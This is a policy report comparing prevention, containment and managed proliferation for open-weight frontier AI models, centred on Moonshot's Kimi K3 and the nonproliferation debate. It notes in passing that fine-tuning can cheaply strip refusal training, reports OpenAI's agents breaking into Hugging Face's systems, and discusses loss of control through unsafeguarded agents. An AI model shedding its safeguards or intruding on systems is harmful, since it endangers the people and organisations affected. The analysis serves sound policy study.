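# Managing the spread of open-weight frontier AI models: sanctions, monitoring, engagement and adaptation compared with prevention

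## What open weights are, who holds them, and what it means to manage their spread

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, copy, change and run it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is one of the largest. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, keeps the weights private, so customers use it by sending requests over the internet and receiving answers.

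The most capable models have so far been closed, with open-weight models some months behind. Most uses of both are harmless. The policy problem is a few abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen, that no government wants everyone to have. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with such an ability, it cannot recall them. Governments can try to stop publication, slow the spread, or prepare for many people having copies, and they disagree about how much each can achieve.

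### Weights, copies and why publication is final

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to predict the next fragment of text, or token. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses only 104 billion of them for each token, because nearly every layer contains 896 sub-networks, known as experts, and a routing step picks 16 of them each time. This saves a lot of computation but much less memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

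A holder, meaning anyone who has a copy of the weights, can also fine-tune the model, which means changing the weights by training it further on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own documents, and someone else might do it to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning needed to make such a change, and it is often small.

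The developer of a closed model keeps considerable control over it, because every request passes through computers that the developer runs or rents. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the developer can detect misuse, cut off users, repair safeguards when someone finds a hole in them, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, because other people can then run copies on their own machines. The developer can still close the download page, which AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says slows the spread. The paper also suggests releasing a safer replacement so that people drop the old version sooner. Neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded.

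People often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software comes as code that a programmer can read, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it. Nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights in that way, or rebuild them without the training data and procedure. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* explains that K3 is not fully open source because Moonshot has not released all the data or every part of the process. Its licence also carries conditions. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, gives Moonshot credit for using "open weight" throughout its own materials, whereas the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) calls the model "open source". The wording matters when a law exempts open-source software, because K3 would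 qualify for the exemption only on a loose reading of the term.

### Kimi K3, from announcement to private copies

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard, The Wire China reported. The weights were not yet public, so for eleven days K3 was in practice a closed model. Its developer was the only known holder, and a government that wanted to stop the spread would have had one company to deal with. A page on Hugging Face, an American site where developers publish models for download, counted down to the release on 27 July. With about seven hours left, that page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), showed 1,821 people waiting.

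Moonshot released K3's weights late on 27 July and announced that everyone could now download and deploy the model, for internal research or inside products sold to others (Beijing Daily, *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署*, 2026). The full set on Hugging Face is 1.56 terabytes in 118 files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. Downloading it takes roughly three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection running at full speed. Hugging Face is also a holder of the weights, and it is unusually exposed because it has a known address and a great many people download from it.

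Paid hosts followed on the same day. In this report, a host is a company that stores weights for download or runs an open-weight model for paying customers. When Willison looked, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, listed seven providers of K3, most of them charging the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Fireworks AI, an American host, would fine-tune K3 as well as run it, on servers in the United States, and promised to retain no customer data (*Kimi K3 on Fireworks*). Two days later Together AI (2026), another American host, announced a partnership with Moonshot covering all of Moonshot's future open-weight models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that by 30 July Microsoft's cloud customers could also buy K3 through Fireworks, using the billing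 and identity systems they already had.

Moonshot's only remaining hold over the hosts is legal. The K3 licence requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement if its group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Smaller hosts and businesses that run K3 for their own staff do not need one. The clause gives Moonshot some influence over large, law-abiding companies that it can find and sue, but it has no technical effect on the files.

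Businesses can use K3 through a host or download it and run it on their own servers. The software company Replit, whose president praised K3 in the Fireworks announcement, offers it inside a design product. A customer that only sends requests to a host does not hold the weights and loses access if the host drops the model. A business that runs its own copy is a holder and can keep using the model if a host drops it. Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face already lists a server for running K3 this way.

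Modified copies of a model, or derivatives, also circulate. Unsloth, a developer of tools for running models, published a converted version of K3, and a Hugging Face user called qtum made a smaller version from that one. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* describes reducing most of the weights to between one and two bits each and removing 64 of the 896 experts in each layer, chosen because little of the model's activity passed through them. The result takes up 503 gibibytes, about a third of the original size, and ran at about seven tokens a second on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 processors and two terabytes of memory. The changes reduced quality, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of text, from 1.35 to 1.96. qtum also warns that the standard conversion tool copies the author's name from the old file into the new one, so a derivative can circulate under the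 name of someone who had no part in making it.

A private individual can therefore hold K3, but only by owning or renting a powerful server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. By mid-2027, someone with such a card may be able to run a model about as good as K3.

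States also hold copies and need no permission to do so. AISI announced before the release that it would test K3 as soon as the weights were out, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British test found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. Criminal groups are the hardest holders to document because they do not announce themselves. They can download the same files and rent the same servers, which also frees them from the developer's rules. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, points out that whoever has the weights decides what the model may be used for, and K3 accepts many requests that Fable 5 refuses.

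K3's weights went from one holder to an unknown number in under two weeks. The process began again in early November, when Moonshot put a successor's weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This was about fourteen weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights.

### Prevention, containment and managed proliferation

Prevention is policy that aims to keep a dangerous capability from any unapproved holder, so it has failed once one of them has it. Containment accepts some spread and tries to limit its speed, scale or reach. It has failed if the capability spreads about as fast and as far as it would have without the policy. Managed proliferation accepts that many holders exist and tries to reduce the harm they do. It can succeed even while copies multiply, as long as the harm stays low.

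All three definitions concern a capability, which more than one file may provide and which can be of two kinds. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and it gets cheaper to reach every year. A frontier target is whatever the most capable systems can do at a given time, and reaching it stays expensive.

Suppose the United States banned its developers from publishing the weights of any model above a set level of hacking skill. The ban would aim at prevention, and it might well stop the spread of American weights, except through leaks or theft. But it would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot. If one of them published an equally skilled model some months later, unapproved holders would still get the capability. The ban would only have delayed them, and so would have worked as containment. To achieve prevention,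 a ban has to bind every developer able to reach the set level, and the number of developers able to reach any fixed level keeps growing.

A limit on chip exports is containment from the start. It makes training new models, and running existing ones for many users, slower and more expensive for those it reaches, but it doesn't ban publication or remove copies. Someone without good processors can have all 1.56 terabytes of K3 and get little use from them. Compression like qtum's reduces the hardware needed, but seven tokens a second is enough for one patient user and far too slow for running hundreds of attacks at once. For frontier models, the limit comes closer to prevention if it holds, because the most capable systems need the most chips. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware and of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on its outputs.

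A programme that pays hospitals to install security updates faster is a form of managed proliferation that doesn't change who has which model. Faster updates matter because a software repair reveals the flaw it fixes, and attackers can exploit that flaw until the update is installed. Epoch AI demonstrated this in October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used repairs to the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Hospitals are slow to install updates. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. The programme would also help against attackers who use closed models or no model.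 It would not have helped in the window that Epoch AI tested, because hospitals cannot install an update until the software's maker ships it, so shortening that window depends on the makers.

The policies also depend on one another. Delay is useful mainly if people use the extra time, and patching takes time that delay can provide. This time is called the adaptation buffer, and it runs from when someone foresees or demonstrates a dangerous capability to when that capability becomes widely available.

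American policy has leaned toward management before. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for emerging risks but not to restrict them for now. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and wanted the government to build the capacity to act if that changed.

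### How far behind, and how widely used

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures it for general ability and, more recently, for hacking. AISI measures it only for hacking.

| Measured by | Models or period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
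| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of Epoch AI's recalculations on resampled test scores. If its score has to be higher outright, the lag becomes six months. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

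Even six months may understate the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a model does worse when its host runs it badly.

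AISI's range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. The open-weight models were cheaper to run. An attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

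None of the open-weight models in that study had matched the jump in hacking skill that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI declines to predict when one will. Epoch AI's longer cyber figure in October could mean that the jump is taking longer to copy, or it could come from a different set of tests. A lag of about half a year seems fair for planning, though it rests on a handful of models.

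How widely people use the Chinese models is much less certain. Hosts can count the requests they serve, but nobody can count what runs on private machines, and download totals do not show how many copies are in use. Any market share drawn from one host's figures therefore describes only that host's customers. The available evidence concerns availability and particular users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that DeepSeek's R1, which drew enormous attention in January 2025, did no economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Fireworks lists Kimi among more than 20 open models that it serves through Microsoft's platform, where companies that would never consider downloading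 a Chinese model can easily use one.

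## The argument for prevention, premise by premise

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may soon appear in open ones. Some people conclude that governments must work much harder to prevent this. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), makes the fullest version of their case. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They take the word "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy and apply it to rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Another part of their strategy covers rivalry between the United States and China, in which each side deters the other by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. They consider rogue actors too unpredictable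 to deter, so they want to limit what such groups can obtain.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

One of the three parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' plan is compute security, which means knowing where every advanced AI chip is and keeping it away from smugglers. They concentrate on chips because the amount of computing used in training closely predicts a model's test results, with a correlation above 95%. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips are still there, with the help of tamper-evident cameras. New firmware, a chip's low-level software, could make the chip estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country, or stop working unless it regularly received a fresh cryptographic permission. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that firmware would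 reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to zero.

Information security protects the weights and the research ideas behind them. They ask only that a developer be able to withstand well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They think keeping out the best state spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, on whom American companies depend. They also consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, because publication would give the weights to terrorists as well. They therefore propose an international agreement to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, which is the proposal that matters most for open-weight models.

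The third part, which they call AI security and others call AI safeguards, covers models that people use through a developer's service. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and checks customers' identities, so that a verified virologist can get answers that an anonymous user cannot. Governments would test these defences, and a developer would be partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm. Nearly all of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone who has the published weights can leave out the filters and identity checks and fine-tune away the refusals, so the third part offers little protection for open-weight models once the second has failed.

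### Five steps, of which four are easier to accept

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), breaks the reasoning behind such plans into five steps:

1. AI is getting better quickly, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point this could make it much easier to carry out massively harmful attacks, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new bioweapon.
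3. Enough people want to do such things that some will try.
4. Society cannot reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.
5. Only hardcore nonproliferation can manage the risk.

Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the first four are basically right and the fifth is probably wrong.

Step 1 has held up well since she wrote, and it now applies to open-weight models too, as GLM-5.3's working attacks on the Firefox browser show. Those attacks also support step 2 for hacking, but the evidence for biology is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that beat experts on virology tests when their safeguards are off, and Toner quotes OpenAI's own assessment that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But a knowledge test leaves out much of the work of an attack. The computer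 scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. A reader could therefore accept that AI makes a biological attack easier and reasonably doubt that it makes one much easier.

For step 3, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. One case from thirty years ago is weak evidence of how many groups would try today. Step 3 doesn't require many groups, though, because step 4 requires only one success.

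Step 4 depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in biology, where a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt service or the software's maker has closed. They make an exception for products that update often, such as the Chrome browser. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about software. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can, yet defenders have benefited most because they have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences.

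The two sides therefore nearly agree about defences today. The argument starts to weaken at step 5, which proposes a policy with no end date based on step 4's description of the present. To justify that policy, a supporter of nonproliferation has to show both that defences cannot improve enough and that nonproliferation would keep working. Toner mainly disputes the second claim.

### How long a price can keep a group out

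Her objection rests on the difference between building a frontier model, which stays expensive, and reaching a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper every year. A government can monitor who might build the world's most powerful system by watching a few enormous data centres. But to keep terrorists from getting a model that can guide a novice through making smallpox, it has to keep that capability out of reach despite the falling cost.

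Suppose such a model costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and a group has $10,000. The price must fall by a factor of 10,000 before the group can train its own. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the price after t years is $100 million divided by r to the power t. Setting that equal to $10,000 and solving for t gives

t = ln(10,000) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(10,000) is about 9.2. The wait thus depends on r, and researchers disagree widely about its value.

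Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability using results from 38 benchmarks. To measure how much ability rises with computing alone, they compared models within families that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They credited the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for this comparison. The newest suggests a factor of 20 a year, and the other two suggest 4 or 5. The full range runs from 1, meaning no fall at all, to 50.

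A more direct method is to find the least computing any model has used to reach each level of ability and measure how quickly that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. The computing needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and by a factor of about 60 when averaged using the author's weights. The author guessed that it would fall by a factor of 20 in the following year, with an 80% chance of a factor between 2 and 200. The post also cites a 2024 estimate of about 3 a year, which came from older models and covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

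The 60 is the least secure of these figures. In the comments on the post, one critic argued that it came mostly from two models that had used computing wastefully. The author removed them and got 44, with the median still at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models for the tests and let them use more computing when they answer, but forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year on the author's measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the published estimates, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

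| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Wait with $10,000 | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2024 estimate cited by MIRI | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

With $10,000, the wait is between just over two years and about 13 years across Epoch AI's 80% range. It would last indefinitely only at the very bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, where the price never falls.

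These rates cover only computing, which is one part of a developer's costs. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, while spending on salaries, data and failed experiments would lengthen it. The formula also applies the same rate to training runs of every size, though some evidence suggests that better methods help large runs more. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design needed about 6 times less computing than an older one in a very small training run, but 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If so, a group with $10,000 gains less from better methods than the table suggests.

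Distillation helps the group. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from with about 3% of the computing. But distillation requires access to a better model, which is one reason developers of closed models try to stop others from training on their outputs. MIRI's author counts distillation as part of the falling cost, while Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models.

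The formula also gives a rough estimate of the delay chip controls could add. If restrictions on smuggling made computing ten times more expensive for the group, its wait would grow by about 1.3 years at the 6x rate and by less than seven months at 60x. That delay is useful, but the price barrier would have to keep growing to keep the same group out indefinitely.

### Publication removes most of the wait

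The estimates so far are for a group that trains its own model. The group doesn't need to do this if any developer trains one and publishes the weights, so everyone's wait depends on how soon the richest developer willing to publish can afford the training. A developer with $10 million could afford the $100 million model after 1.3 years at the 6x rate, or ten months at 16x. If it publishes the weights, the group with $10,000 gets the model then too, instead of after five years at the 6x rate or three at 16x.

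The remaining cost, running the model, is far lower. Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on each Firefox attack, so $10,000 would pay for about ten. The same amount would pay for more than 200 attempts at AISI's simulated company network with GLM-5.2, at about $46 each. The full MIRI post cites an experiment in which language models produced working exploits for about $24 apiece. Running costs also keep falling. According to a study the post cites, the price of a given level of test performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the best models.

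Running costs still limit how much a group can do, and a group that rents from a host can lose access. In biology, the model may be the cheapest thing a group needs, with laboratory work costing far more. But running a published model takes too little computing for chip controls to prevent it. Toner notes that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. The compressed version of Kimi K3 ran on a server with eight, though they were powerful data-centre processors.

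The calculation also implies that the agreement not to publish is the most important of the nonproliferation plan's three parts for preventing misuse by small groups. Controls on chips can delay developers that would otherwise train and publish a dangerous model, but once a developer publishes one, the controls do little to stop a small group from misusing it. The plan therefore depends mainly on every capable developer keeping to the agreement.

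### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. The comparison has considerable merit because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and the industry that makes them is very concentrated. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates their design. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing needed for advanced models.

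The main difference is that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. Toner asks what would happen if it did. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Later they would have to track ever smaller quantities, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The system would become more intrusive and less effective. She thinks AI is in roughly this position, since a task that once took a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

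Inspectors can also tell peaceful uranium work from military work, because a power station can run without fuel enriched to bomb grade. A country that enriches to that level reveals a military purpose. Klyman and Piliero observe that AI has no such line, because the same model can help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI also has many more producers. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments.

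The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that a group of countries can restrict a material only if outsiders can't get it elsewhere. Smugglers already bring Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. The commentary concludes that export controls give a country a limited period of advantage. It also argues that even a single crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves. This contrast is less convincing for the misuse that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, because a model that can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen is dangerous even if better models exist.

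Hendrycks and colleagues point out that governments keep instructions for making biological weapons secret and vet the people who know them, because nobody can take back a recipe once it is public. Open weights are more like these instructions than like uranium, because they too can be copied at almost no cost. The inability to undo publication is the strongest reason to act before it, but it gives no grounds for expecting prevention to succeed, since one person can leak a secret.

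### What the encryption controls do and do not show

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. In the 1990s it placed export controls on encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages private, because officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, officials also proposed that encryption products contain a back door for the government, and they opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts, showing that the controlled item was a piece of text. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking.

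This is good evidence that software is hard to contain with export controls once people have it and want to share it. It is much weaker evidence about how harmful a failure would be. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so the public gained when the controls ended. If controls failed on a model that helps someone break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen, the losses might fall on people who never used it. Controls on training frontier models would also depend on a supply of scarce hardware, which the encryption controls did not.

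Kapoor and Narayanan mention two other cases with different outcomes. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress passed a much narrower version, which applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. But earlier terrorist attacks with dynamite led the country to accept wider surveillance by the FBI. Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge in some cases and not in others, so history does not settle which course is right for AI.

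### The cost of enforcing a line

Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned more with what a government would have to do to achieve nonproliferation than with whether it is possible. They wrote their essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by three criteria: whether it acts on harms that people expect but have not yet seen, whether it restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

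The parts of the nonproliferation plan differ considerably on this test. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call controls on chip exports a modest intervention, since countries routinely restrict sensitive goods. A ban on publishing capable models would have the first two marks, because it would apply before any attack and would fall on developers and their law-abiding users. Whether it had the third would depend on how a government introduced it, because a ban passed by a legislature after open debate would be less extraordinary than one issued by decree.

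They also challenge supporters of such measures to say where the restrictions would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one limit, a model equal to an expert virologist, but a limit fixed at one ability covers more people each year. In the earlier example, at the 6x rate, the $100 million model costs $1 million after 2.6 years and $10,000 after 5.1. A rule that at first applied to a few wealthy companies would by then apply to thousands of small ones, and later to anyone with modest savings. Enforcing it might mean monitoring ordinary computers and what researchers share with one another. This damage to freedom is part of Toner's objection, and falling costs make it worse while also making the policy less effective.

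Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into stronger defences, but they acknowledge that these need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government has been bad at all three. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the executive. If a government can manage only such restrictions, most of the policy they favour may never be carried out.

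### What remains of the case for prevention

Supporters of restrictions do not have to claim that the restrictions would last forever. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung and Hazell say that governments should by default prefer measures that limit harm after misuse has begun, because these interfere less with good uses. They favour restricting access to an ability when the potential harm is especially severe, other measures would not be enough on their own, and the restriction can single out dangerous uses. The case for restricting access grows stronger the more fully these conditions apply.

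A model that could help a novice cause a pandemic would meet the first condition, and might meet the second. Whether it meets the third depends on how people get access to it. The developer of a closed model can give a vaccine laboratory more access than it gives a stranger, and withdraw that access later. Nobody can do this with published weights, so a government has to choose between access for everyone and access for no one. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that some high-risk models should be available only through a developer's service. This has an advantage over publication only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model.

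If a dangerous model, once widely available, brought a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, each year of availability would carry an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Avoiding even one such year would justify considerable restrictions. But delaying the model's spread by a year avoids that loss only if the danger ends on a date that the delay doesn't also push back. For example, if better vaccines and disease monitoring will arrive in 2032 regardless, a one-year delay means one less year of exposure. If work on them starts only when the model appears, the delay postpones the dangerous years without reducing their number.

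Toner supports the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She would extend that gap where a targeted measure can do so, because delay gives society time to adapt. She also finds that many people who speak of nonproliferation want something similar when pressed, such as holding back the open release of a new ability for a year or two. She objects to permanent denial, which is how she reads Hendrycks and colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan believe controls can delay open release by a few months at most, given how close open-weight models already are to the frontier. The measured lag is nearer to their figure than to a year or two, but developers can currently publish when they like, so it does not show how much delay an agreement among them could achieve.

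Such an agreement is easier to imagine because there are few developers at the frontier. Toner herself thinks chip export controls could realistically limit who can build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips that frontier training requires. Some evidence also suggests that progress in methods is concentrated. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most important past advances took large amounts of computing to develop and test, so a country short of chips may depend on others for such advances. But it can still use an advance once it is published. Controlling the largest clusters can slow the arrival of new abilities, but the price of existing ones keeps falling.

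Toner also excludes from her argument the danger that an AI system might itself escape human control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. Someone who fears loss of control more than terrorism could accept everything she says about misuse and still want strict limits on the largest training runs, which are a frontier target.

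Open weights complicate that position. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one individual could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. They mention ChaosGPT as a weak early version; someone instructed it to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. If a model at some level of ability could do serious damage this way, that level would also be a fixed-capability target, and reaching it would cost less every year. Once a developer had published the weights of such a model, anyone could try to use it this way. Limits on the largest clusters might delay the first such model but could not control what happened to copies of it.

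## Limits before publication: release rules, export licences and computing power

Published weights cannot be recalled, so a law can control the weights themselves only before publication. Until then, the weights are usually stored on computers that one known company owns or rents, and a government can give that company orders.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Most of the possible chokepoints come before publication. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, keeps the finished weights private for a while, and then decides whether to publish them. Since January 2025, governments have written or proposed rules for each of these stages.

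### Two American controls on closed models

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, and sorted countries into tiers according to how freely they could buy them. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so a developer would have needed one to install such a model on a server in many foreign countries. But the rule exempted published weights, as American export law generally does with information that anyone can obtain. It therefore left the decision to publish entirely to the developer, who could have released weights to the whole world without a licence even when sending them to one foreign customer required one.

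The rule never had a chance to work, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, removing the country tiers and the control on model weights.

The second American measure was much narrower and took effect at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. By 6 July the order had been withdrawn, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade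 promotion office (深圳市商务发展促进中心).

The directive shows how much control a government has over a closed model, since one letter to one company ended access everywhere. Such control can also be crude. American customers lost access too, although the directive did not apply to them.

The directive probably had little effect on open-weight models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only 34 days later and had probably finished most of its training by 12 June. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable, cutting off foreign access to closed models could slow open-weight developers by denying them answers to train on. But to have much effect, such a limit would have to begin when a closed model first becomes available and include a reliable way to identify who is sending the requests.

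### European duties for the largest open models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the release of models without requiring a licence. Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, though the Act exempts open-source developers from some of this paperwork. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10^25 operations. Even if it publishes the weights, the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

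K3 probably crosses the European threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens and the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 after about 160 trillion. Developers of large models have disclosed training on tens of trillions. If Moonshot used a similar amount, K3 falls between the two thresholds, and the European open-source exemption would not apply to it, whether or not its licence counts as open source.

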